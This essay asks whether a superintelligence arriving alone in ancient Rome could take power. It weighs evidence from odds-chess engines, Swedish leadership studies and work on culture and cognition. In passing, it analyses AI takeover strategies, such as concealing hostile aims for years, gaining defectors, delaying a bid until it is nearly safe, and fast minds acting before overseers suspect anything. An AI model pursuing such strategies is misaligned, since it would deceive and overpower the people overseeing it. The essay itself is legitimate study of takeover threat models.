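The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details don't matter because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal answered that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and concluded that no intelligence can overcome a large enough imbalance of resources.

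Material is worth less to people who don't know how to use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, the rank below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder it away. titotal's father used to play titotal without his queen and still win many of the games. Narváez similarly gained little from his horses in Florida.

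### Why Stockfish was the wrong opponent

Readers soon objected that titotal had tested an engine that isn't designed to play from behind. Stockfish looks for the move that turns out best if the opponent replies perfectly, which works well when the sides are equal. In a lost position, every move loses to perfect replies, so the engine picks the one that loses most slowly. One reader noticed that in losing endgames Stockfish often moves its king away from the action to delay checkmate by a few moves, which makes the human's job easier.

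A person in the same position would set a trap. Suppose a player who is a rook down can make either a quiet move that changes nothing or a trap that wins the queen if the opponent misses one difficult reply. If the opponent finds the reply, the trap loses a knight. With a queen worth 9 points and a knight worth 3, the trap gains an average of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 3 = 7.8 points against someone who misses the reply nine times in ten. Stockfish would never play it, because its calculation counts only the reply that refutes the trap.

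The grandmaster Aman Hambleton gave away his queen for a pawn within the first few moves of every game and still reached a rating of 2,100 on Chess.com. He did it by complicating the position, refusing exchanges and letting his opponents run short of time.

### Teaching an engine to expect mistakes

Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is a free engine whose neural network learned chess mainly by playing against itself. Over the past three years, volunteers have adapted it for odds games. They first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself, and then trained special networks.

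Leela trained by playing with a piece missing against networks that imitate people, including Maia. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia predicts a human's exact move up to 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 38 per cent for Stockfish. According to Kaufman, each odds network needed 100,000 to 500,000 games. Kolby McGowan, another developer, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours during training. The network therefore learns handicapped play for one colour and human play for the other, and can look for moves that people tend not to refute.

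When Leela examined more positions before moving, it got better at odds chess up to a point and then got worse. A deeper search finds the opponent's best reply to each trap and evaluates the trap as if the human will play that reply, so Leela no longer sets it. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes this remaining problem and largely solves it.

Joshi's solution limits how well the simulated opponent plays in the engine's search. Suppose the search has tried the human's replies to a trap 50 times, choosing a natural-looking capture 30 times and the move that refutes the trap 20 times. An ordinary search would then concentrate on the refutation. Joshi's version keeps the split at 60 to 40 however much longer it runs, while it continues to improve its own side's moves. This had a large effect at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

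| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against people online, the change was worth about 150 rating points.

The resulting style looks odd. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, describes how Leela retreats a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange and chooses pawn formations that few humans have seen before. Avoiding exchanges directly counters titotal's method.

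### Results against masters and grandmasters

The change is clearest at knight odds. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that an earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. With its first special network, Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws, although he had 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move.

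In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, even the best players do badly. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14 to 2 at knight odds. Another top grandmaster, Alexey Sarana, lost 12.5 to 0.5, according to a discussion titled *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Nakamura expected a rook to help him much more than a knight, but he also lost at rook odds, 9.5 to 4.5.

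More time helps the human a lot. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six against Leela at knight odds. All six losses came in the ten fastest games, and he was unbeaten in the four slower ones. In the longer match that followed, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat Leela at knight odds. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* says the score was close enough that beating grandmasters at classical speed is a realistic goal for Leela.

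The best test of rook odds took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Nineteen players, some of them taking other handicaps, had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5, which is a score of 22 out of 31, or 71 per cent. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to playing about 155 points better than the opponents, whose average rating was 2,166, so Leela performed at about 2,321 without a rook. It moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent by Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

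Playing without a queen is harder. The international master Levy Rozman beat Leela 3 to 2 at queen odds, with five minutes a game plus three seconds a move. In March 2026 the developers offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games in which it gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won by 20 to 14, after a losing record on his first day. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, even though its starting position was lost by textbook standards.

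Together these results give rough estimates of the rating a human needs to score half the points.

| Leela's handicap | Blitz (about 3 to 5 minutes) | Long games (90 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Higher than Liang's, Sarana's or Nakamura's | About 2,600 |
| Rook | About 2,900 | About 2,400 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | About 2,600 | No estimate |
| Queen | About 2,350 | No estimate |

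### What is left of titotal's estimate

At queen odds, titotal scored nine out of ten against Stockfish. The break-even rating against today's Leela in blitz is 2,350, which is 1,250 points above titotal's 1,100, so the Elo formula predicts that titotal would score one point in about 1,300 games. At rook odds, longer thinking time is worth about 600 points to the human. If that also held at queen odds, titotal could expect one point in about 43 long games. This second figure is little more than a guess, but the true one is surely far below nine in ten. Kaufman, a 78-year-old grandmaster, says he usually loses to Leela at queen odds in blitz and usually wins when he has more time.

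titotal's exchange rate was therefore badly wrong as a measure of what skill can do. It measured one engine's skill at a task nobody had designed it for. The same could be true of Leela, which its developers are still improving. It learned from an average of many human players, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that it could do better by studying the past games of the particular person in front of it.

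But titotal's broader conclusion still holds. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess played Leela with its bishops and knights removed. After several losses and a stalemate, the reader won by exchanging pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger. All of this took about 40 minutes. The online results probably also overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to move on to something harder, and many play as fast as the engine does even though they could take longer.

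In the *Queen for Knight challenge* discussion (Kaufman 2026), another participant, Graham Laight, points out that Leela can't win or even draw from such a position unless the human blunders. No improvement to Leela would change this, because a player who never made mistakes would beat any opponent who started without a queen. How much material a better player can give away therefore depends on how often the opponent makes mistakes, and on whether the better player can induce more of them.

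### From the board to Rome

In chess terms, the newcomer in Rome has only a king. A lone king can't win against anyone, because checkmate takes at least one other piece. If Rome were like chess, the newcomer couldn't conquer it.

The rules of chess, however, forbid nearly everything the newcomer would do first. For example, a bishop can't change sides. Politics is more like shogi, the Japanese form of chess, in which a captured piece joins the army that captured it. If one of ten legions defects to an opponent with eight, each side has nine. Octavian gained most of Lepidus's army through such defections, without a battle.

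The newcomer can also put off the fight. Chess players know from the first move that they are enemies, and titotal's argument about AI likewise assumes that people discover a hostile machine early, while they still hold most of the resources. Several readers replied that discovering it would itself be a contest of intelligence. In Rome, a merchant with secret ambitions could spend twenty years getting richer without anyone opposing him. Unlike a chess player, he would also face several opponents with different aims, and could make peace with one while he fought another, as Severus did when he appeased Albinus and fought Niger.

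These differences favour skill, some of them strongly, but others favour material. Leela lost 5 of its 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem, a result that rightly delighted its developers. But an agent that died at its first defeat, with the same chance of losing each time, would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving six such games. A chess player who is ahead in material can exchange pieces to simplify the position, but a Roman governor could have his opponent killed. He could also spend weeks thinking about a suspicious estate and asking other people about it, so his situation was more like a long game than blitz.

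Chess players can also see the whole board, whereas the newcomer could not see an informer's letter on its way to the emperor, or discover it by any amount of calculation.

Winning without major pieces also takes practice. Stockfish was already far better at ordinary chess than any human, but that wasn't enough to beat an amateur when it played without its queen. Leela had to learn how people make mistakes, which it did over hundreds of thousands of games in which losing had no consequences. This suggests that understanding Romans would be worth more to a superintelligence than abstract cleverness. It might need far fewer attempts than Leela did, but it could hardly attempt a coup more than once.

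### Does a more complex game reward intelligence more?

Many of titotal's critics thought that chess understates the value of intelligence because it is too simple. At noughts and crosses, anyone who has learned a few rules can draw against any opponent. Skill matters much more in chess, which has far more possible positions. The real world has more possibilities still, and one reader compared humans in it to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess and forgetting half the rules. AISafety.info assumed something similar when it argued that a better mind wins wherever there are enough strategies to find surprising ones. The near-beginner's victory supports this, since Leela lost most of its advantage once it had few moves to choose from.

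The opposing argument is that the real world adds chance as well as more choices. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day a year from now, so a genius would barely beat a fool at a single forecast of that kind. Good plans also need a wide margin for error, which rules out many clever ones. On this view, intelligence helps on average over a long time but may not decide a single struggle for power.

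One reply was that the genius would still be much better at forecasting the weather two days ahead. The sceptic answered that winning an election requires planning a year ahead, and that anyone can predict tomorrow's polls from today's.

Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by complexity. A better mind can find more good moves when there are more options, but finding them matters less to the result when chance plays a larger part. If a contest has many options and a lot of chance, the result depends on the number of rounds. If the cleverer side wins each round 55 per cent of the time, it wins a majority of 101 rounds about 84 per cent of the time and a majority of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

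Go is another possible test, since it has a much larger board than chess and far more possible positions. One of titotal's critics reports that the engine KataGo can give the world's best players a head start of three or four stones and have an even game. It is hard to say whether that is a larger handicap than a rook, because there is no common unit for Go stones and chess pieces.

In Rome, the number of rounds depends on the plan. Someone who trades, lends money and makes friends plays hundreds of small rounds and can lose many of them without being ruined. A bid for the throne is usually a single round, and Sejanus was executed after losing his. A careful agent would delay the bid until success in the small rounds had made it nearly safe, but an agent in a human body could not wait much longer than Tiberius, who became emperor at 54.

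## What measured leaders show: intelligence, personality and height

Nobody has devised a rating for the ability to seize power, as there is for chess. In his essay of May 2026, Patel doubts that such a rating would have much to do with intelligence. He observes that physicists do not run the world, and that extreme power may correlate even less with scientific ability than with height. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. In his view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he heads as legitimate.

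Patel also argues that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Many of the national figures rest on small and unrepresentative samples. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. The newcomer in Rome is also a single individual, so on this view would gain less from intelligence than a country does.

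Readers raised several good objections. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence matters even though the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and they also need other traits, such as charisma and a strong desire for power. Another pointed out that no physicist has read every book on every other subject too. Others said that an AI can copy itself and become a group, though the Rome scenario rules this out. One reader doubted that we can learn anything from powerful individuals, because history happened only once and, with different luck, another driven man would have led the Soviet Union instead of Stalin.

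That last problem is much smaller if we look at thousands of leaders, and Sweden has the records to do it.

### Swedish chief executives

For decades, Sweden called up nearly every young man at about 18 for two days of military tests. Each man took a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist then interviewed him and gave him a score for qualities such as independence, persistence, emotional stability, sociability and willingness to take responsibility, with no credit for wanting to be a soldier.

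*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) matched the results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with records of who ran Swedish companies from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men had been chief executives (CEOs), and 148 had run companies with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion).

The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the average member of each group was above the average man. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points or 6.5 centimetres of height, and a man one standard deviation above average exceeds about 84 per cent of other men.

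| Group | Cognitive ability | Non-cognitive ability | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs of small companies | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| CEOs of large companies | 1.04 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| Doctors | 1.21 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Engineers | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The heads of large companies stood out more for intelligence than for height, which contradicts Patel's guess about height, although running a company is far from holding extreme power. The data fit his remark about physicists better. The CEOs were less intelligent than doctors and about as intelligent as engineers, and they stood out mainly for their interview scores. Fewer than one in five of the large-company CEOs were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability.

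In a given year, about 1.1 per cent of the men were running a company of some size. With the other two traits held equal, an extra standard deviation of height raised a man's chance to about 1.2 per cent, cognitive ability raised it to 1.4, and non-cognitive ability to 1.7. These effects can be compared fairly because a standard deviation is about equally rare in each trait. By this measure, personality helped about twice as much as intelligence, and an extra centimetre of height helped nearly as much as an extra IQ point.

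The comparison is slightly biased against intelligence, because the army designed the interview to find future leaders and the psychologist saw each man's test results beforehand. Getting on with people also takes some thought, so a superintelligence would have part of what the interview measured, but not necessarily the rest, such as steady nerves.

Strength got Maximinus into the Roman cavalry, but the large-company CEOs had been almost exactly average in strength at 18, though well above average in endurance on an exercise bicycle.

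Adams and colleagues then combined the three traits, weighting each by how much it had helped men to become CEOs. The typical large-company CEO was in the top 5 per cent on this score, but so were more than 60,000 other men. Some of them no doubt preferred medicine or research, but about 18,000 had gone into corporate management, where people usually hope to reach the top. A man in the top 5 per cent was about twenty times as likely as other men to head a large company, but his chance was still only about one in 800.

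Adams and colleagues suggest that the rest may come down to experience, connections and luck, such as an early internship that speeds up a career. Heirs who ran their family's company started with the advantage of a name, as Octavian did, and were only 0.3 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. Founders of family companies, who are the closest match to the newcomer because nobody promoted them, scored almost the same. They evidently didn't need to be brilliant, though most of their companies were small.

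### Swedish politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study people who had run for public office. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, and members of parliament were 0.84 above. Their interview scores were about as far above average. The scores rose at every step from losing candidates to local councillors, mayors and members of parliament.

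Here too, doctors and political scientists were more intelligent, on average, than members of parliament. On the army's nine-point scale for cognitive ability, doctors averaged 7.4, political scientists at universities 6.8 and members of parliament 6.4. Doctors alone outnumbered members of parliament by more than eighty to one. Members of parliament had the highest average interview score of the three groups, at 6.6, compared with 6.5 for doctors and 5.8 for political scientists.

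Family background, such as having rich parents, seems to explain only part of the politicians' high scores. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their brothers and found a gap in cognitive ability 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the general population. The councillors' fathers had also earned about the same as other men of their generation.

High office in Rome required a fortune, so ability probably counted for less in Roman politics than in Swedish politics, at least in peacetime. Civil war gave obscure men like Agrippa a chance to rise that Swedish party lists don't offer. But Agrippa rose by serving Octavian, and Swedish mayors, unlike contenders for power in Rome's civil wars, didn't have to take office from people who were willing to kill to keep it.

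### Other countries and smaller societies

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples from earlier research and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. Many samples included only people an employer or college had already selected, so the people in them were unusually alike in intelligence. Correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.27.

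A correlation of 0.27 means that people one standard deviation above average in intelligence are, on average, 0.27 standard deviations above average as leaders. Someone at that level of leadership would be ahead of about 61 per cent of the group. If we picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would be the better leader about 59 per cent of the time.

Judge said in the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004) that intelligence helps a leader, but that the best leaders have a compelling vision and can motivate people. In an earlier review, he and other colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between leadership and five broad personality traits taken together. This agrees with the Swedish evidence that personality matters more than intelligence.

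The 2004 review also found that leadership correlated more strongly with perceived intelligence than with intelligence test scores. Hobbes would have expected this, since followers can reward only the ability they notice. Being a leader may also make someone seem more intelligent, because people assume that whoever is in charge must be clever.

The same doubt applies to evidence from smaller societies. *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies* (Garfield, Syme and Hagen) examines 1,212 passages by anthropologists, covering 59 mostly nonindustrial populations, for 109 features of leadership. Intelligence, knowledge and settling disputes were among the few features that seemed universal. But the anthropologists mostly recorded what people said about their leaders, and did not test the leaders' intelligence.

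Strength hardly mattered in Swedish companies but seems to matter more in such societies. Christopher von Rueden and colleagues studied the Tsimane, who live by farming, hunting and fishing in the Bolivian lowlands, and found that their elected leaders tended to be physically strong and have many relatives. Garfield et al. (2025) argue that leaders everywhere draw on material, social, bodily and "neural" capital. Neural capital includes intelligence, knowledge, personality and supernatural abilities, like the one Eunus seemed to have when he breathed fire.

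### Can a leader be too intelligent?

One of Patel's readers suspected that ten more IQ points would have made Trump worse at winning power, because a man who pauses to think looks weak on television. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a more careful version of this idea in 1985. In his theory, followers have to understand a leader, and the leader also has to worry about rivals clever enough to find fault with him.

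Simonton assumed that people can follow someone who is up to about one standard deviation more intelligent than they are. Let *x* be the leader's intelligence, in standard deviations above the group's average, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of the group who are less intelligent than that. The leader's influence is then

[Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*x*)]

The first bracket is the share of people who are less intelligent than the leader but can still follow him, and the second is the share who are more intelligent and may criticise him. The difference is greatest when *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, where 31 per cent of the group are potential followers and 12 per cent potential critics. A leader three standard deviations above the average has almost no critics, but only 2 per cent of the group can follow him.

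*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the theory on middle managers, most of them at seven multinational companies. Colleagues rated how the managers led, and 171 of them also took a 12-minute intelligence test. The managers' subordinates had an estimated average IQ of about 106, so the theory predicted that managers with an IQ of about 124 would be rated best. The ratings actually peaked at an IQ of about 120 and fell at higher IQs.

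The evidence for the fall comes from very few people. The managers' average IQ was 111, and if their scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 were above 130. The ratings also measured what colleagues thought of the managers, not what the managers achieved. Antonakis and colleagues stress this difference, and point out that historians give higher ratings to the American presidents who seem to have been more intelligent, although the brightest won election by the narrowest margins. In Sweden, Adams and colleagues looked for a similar peak in CEOs' pay and found none, even among men in the top 1 per cent for cognitive ability.

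The theory also assumes that a clever leader can't simplify his message without sounding condescending. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that the peak would disappear if he could. Some people can. Julius Caesar, one of the best-educated men in Rome, was famous for his plain prose. A superintelligence that understood Romans better than they understood each other should be able to do the same, so it probably wouldn't have this handicap.

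### Beyond the human range

A trait that is only weakly correlated with leadership can still make a large difference to a person's chance of reaching a rare position. Suppose a post always goes to the best leader in a group of 100,000, and the correlation between intelligence and leadership is 0.27. Someone of average intelligence then has about one chance in 210,000 of getting the post, while someone with an IQ of 145 has about one in 6,000. The second person is about 35 times as likely to get the post, but will still almost certainly fail.

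If each standard deviation of intelligence adds 0.27 standard deviations of leadership, a mind thirty standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be about eight above average as a leader, better than anyone who has ever lived. If we instead extend the curve that Antonakis and colleagues fitted to their managers, the same mind comes out nearly 200 standard deviations below average. The two lines look much alike in the middle of the human range, where most of the data lie, so we can't tell from the data which line to follow, or whether either holds for a mind so far outside that range.

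IQ only ranks people against each other, so even the thirty standard deviations don't correspond to a real score. With eight billion people alive, we would expect the most intelligent to have an IQ of about 195, a little over six standard deviations above average.

A correlation depends on how much people differ, so this weak one is not evidence against superintelligence either. Suppose that human intelligence varied ten times as much as it does, and that each IQ point had the same effect on leadership as now. Intelligence would then account for 89 per cent of the differences between people in leadership, instead of 7 per cent. The correlation rose for the same reason, though by less, when Judge, Colbert and Ilies corrected for samples in which people were rather alike in intelligence. The careers of Swedish managers therefore don't show that intelligence has little effect in general. Luck,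 height and family may matter so much among humans partly because humans are so similar in intelligence.

### The army led by a dog

Alexander made much the same argument in 2012, in the comments under another of Kruel's posts. Kruel had written that intelligence seldom makes people win, and that very high IQ has no correlation with might and power. The Swedish studies show that he was wrong about the correlation if heading a company or sitting in parliament counts as power. Alexander instead replied that Kruel was looking at tiny differences, like the one between a village idiot and Einstein, and should consider the difference between a human and a dog. He argued that if a human led one army and a dog led the other, the human would win every time. Alexander said that by "very high IQ" he meant an IQ of at least five digits.

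Kruel asked what evidence there was that a five-digit IQ could exist. He argued that humans are already Turing complete, meaning that with enough time and paper they can carry out any computation a computer can. An AI might therefore be faster and less biased than a human, but the gap between it and us would not be like the gap between us and dogs. He also thought that Alexander underestimated how fragile an AI would be and how much raw power and luck decide battles, and that even a mind with a five-digit IQ would need a lot of help.

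Another commenter replied that being "only" faster could be enough. If a machine thinks a billion times as fast as a person, the person would need about 114,000 years to do the thinking the machine does in an hour. The machine might also use better methods of thinking, and would never get bored. The commenter agreed with Kruel that the comparison with dogs was misleading, but still expected the AI to win many contests outright.

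Turing completeness is a poor reason to think that the intelligence gap must be small. Kruel's request for evidence of a gap was fair in an argument about real AI, but it doesn't affect the Roman question, which assumes one. His point about power and luck is still relevant. The evidence from Sweden supports it for humans, since thousands of gifted people never reach the top, but doesn't support either man's view of what would happen with a much larger gap.

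Alexander's example shows that some differences in intelligence are too large for luck to overcome. But it doesn't isolate the commander's intelligence, because he never says who the soldiers are. If both armies are human, the dog's soldiers will ignore it and follow a sergeant, so the contest is between two humans. If the dog leads other dogs, the human side also has thousands of soldiers with human minds, hands and weapons. In either case, the human commander starts with an obedient army, which the newcomer in Rome still has to get.

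Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that clever people habitually forget this difficulty. He borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for everything that goes wrong when people carry out a plan, and says that most of it comes from other people. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in secret with a few advisers. His informants, spies and officers gave him the reports they thought he wanted, and he badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. Elkus concludes that even a dictator's intelligence is of limited use when the people he depends on have reasons to mislead him.

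A superintelligence would at least suspect such reports, and could compare them or test an informant with a question whose answer it already knew. Elkus accepts that his argument doesn't rule out an AI takeover. But he is right that a planner needs time, and has to trust people, to find out what is true, and the superintelligence would begin with no informants.

Alexander also gave his human enough time to plan and enough access to "the products of other humans". Without those, the contest is much less one-sided. A person alone in a winter forest, with no clothes, fire or tools, is far more intelligent than the wolves there but would not become the leader of the pack, and might not live until spring. People did eventually get the descendants of wolves to obey them, but they did it in groups, over many generations, with spears and fires their parents had taught them to make.

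## A genius raised by Aristotle: intelligence, inherited knowledge and AI today

A gifted child who grew up among wolves would have to invent even fire. Dean Ball, in *2023*, an essay he published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2026, gives his genius a better start. He imagines a baby who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, 500 or even 1,000, and whom Aristotle raises in ancient Greece. Would this person invent all of modern science within a few years or decades? Ball strongly doubts it. (The numbers just mean "enormously intelligent".)

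Ball is an American policy analyst who now works for OpenAI. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he was the main staff writer of the US government's AI Action Plan. He distinguishes knowledge from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to find patterns in data, and he considers whoever needs fewer observations to be smarter. Ball assumes that Aristotle was more intelligent than he is, but expects that he would beat Aristotle in a biology or physics test, although Aristotle helped found both subjects.

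Like the newcomer who would have made the 2012 exercise a fairer test of AI, this child has a far better mind than anyone alive but only the knowledge of the time. The child could still make some discoveries with simple tools. Mathematics needs little more than a stick and some sand, and the child might get further in it than everyone before the twentieth century. Dropping two stones from a roof would show in an afternoon that Aristotle was wrong to think a much heavier stone falls much faster. But the child would need a microscope and then years of watching patients to find out that tiny organisms cause disease, and making a microscope requires clear glass and a way of grinding lenses.

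In 343 BC Philip of Macedon hired Aristotle to tutor his 13-year-old son, later known as Alexander the Great. Alexander inherited the throne at 20, along with the army his father had built, and used that army to overthrow the Persian empire. Theophrastus worked with Aristotle for much longer, but he became a scholar, taking over Aristotle's school and writing excellent books about plants.

### Why humans have power over chimpanzees

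The most common argument on the other side is AISafety.info's comparison with chimpanzees, which holds that we have power over them because we are more intelligent. The writer David Chapman objects in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The technologies that changed this accumulated only in the last few thousand years. Chapman attributes them to cultural evolution, since people had apparently not become innately more intelligent.

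If our species is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, people spent 96 per cent of their history without farms, towns or metal tools. Chapman still goes too far, because long before anyone farmed, people had crossed the sea to Australia and were living in Arctic Siberia, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. But those people depended on boats, needles and warm clothes, and no one person had worked out how to make them all.

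In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of what Bob has came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence without culture gets you almost nothing, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

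*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay, takes this idea to its extreme. It argues that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence, and that humans instead have a much stronger instinct to imitate. Psychologists have tested a similar claim.

### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were too young for school or reading to have helped them. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following a person's gaze, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

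On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and the two ape species between 33 and 36 per cent. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on the physical tasks too. Their advantage was in learning from others, which a species needs to do to build up knowledge over generations.

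There are several reasons for caution. A human ran every test, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children had also been talking for about a year. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared half-grown or adult apes with very young children. A human adult would have got nearly all the physical tasks right too.

The tests may also be too blunt to detect differences in reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported a similar result for ravens. If the tests can't distinguish a chimpanzee from a baboon, they could easily miss a real difference between a chimpanzee and a child. The tests are therefore good evidence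 that humans are exceptional at learning from each other from an early age, but weak evidence that humans reason no better than apes.

### Burke and Wills at Cooper's Creek

Capable adults can struggle to survive when they lose access to the right inherited knowledge, as the Burke and Wills expedition shows. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, Robert O'Hara Burke, William Wills, John King and Charles Gray became the first Europeans to cross Australia from south to north in February 1861. Gray died on the way back. The others ran out of food and got stuck at Cooper's Creek, because their camels were dead and they couldn't carry enough water to cross the desert to the nearest outpost, at Mount Hopeless. The local Yandruwandha people seemed to be thriving in the same place, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*

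The Yandruwandha gave the explorers fish, and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke disliked depending on people he thought inferior, and rudely refused gifts of food, according to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*. The explorers then tried to make nardoo cakes themselves, but didn't know that nardoo is poisonous unless soaked in water. Two of them slowly died of starvation and a lack of vitamin B1. King, the only survivor, then went to the Yandruwandha, who treated him as one of their own until a rescue party arrived in September.

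In *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture based on his book of the same name, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) uses this story to question whether intelligence explains how humans came to live in so many different habitats. The case is strong because the poison acts over weeks, its effects are easy to mistake for hunger, and nobody in 1861 had heard of vitamins. A much more intelligent person would have had to reason from the same misleading symptoms, with little time to experiment on themselves.

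But a more sensible man than Burke would have accepted the fish and asked to see how the cakes were made. *The Aboriginal Story of Burke and Wills* (2024) argues that the explorers had already endangered themselves by taking no Aboriginal companions from Cooper's Creek to the north coast, although such men usually guided expeditions and found food and water for them. King survived without being a genius, because he went to the people who knew how to live there. A superintelligence that arrived in Rome knowing nothing about the place could do the same, and would learn from its hosts much faster than King did.

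### Why apes did not build cities

People who believe the chimpanzee argument can reasonably reply that only human minds could have built up so much culture. Herrmann's chimpanzees had grown up in close contact with people and saw human tools all the time, but didn't learn to make them. The skills that helped the children, such as working out what someone intends and copying what works, are mostly mental. Learning is part of intelligence even in the narrow sense, so the ape experiments suggest which part of intelligence mattered most, rather than showing that intelligence was unimportant.

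Ability also matters among people who share a culture. According to *Limits to Learning*, the existing ideas of physics happened to combine in Einstein's brain. One reader agreed that Einstein couldn't have discovered general relativity a thousand years earlier, but didn't believe that any other educated person of his time would have discovered it instead.

The reply preserves a more modest version of the argument. A difference in brains gave humans enormous power over chimpanzees, but gaining that power took many thousands of years and the work of a great many people. It doesn't follow that one individual with a better brain could gain such power within a lifetime, as the newcomer in Rome would have to.

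### How much can a fast mind learn from a little evidence?

According to Ball, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky does expect Aristotle's pupil to invent modern science. Yudkowsky's best-known argument for this is a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, each getting brighter or dimmer by exactly the same factor. People treat this as a message in ones and zeros. It stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 digits.

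The world's best minds study the message for ten years and narrow it down to two main theories, one of which is that it shows a picture of objects in a universe with five dimensions of space. A second picture then rules out the other theory, and by the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as the physicists expect. The senders turn out to be slow, rather stupid aliens, and the humans eventually learn enough about them to act in their world before the aliens suspect anything. That last stage takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times as fast.

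Yudkowsky concludes from the story that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The amount anyone can learn from data is limited, because one extra bit (a single one or zero) can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but this limit is very high. Twenty bits could pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones, and the message in the story has over four million bits.

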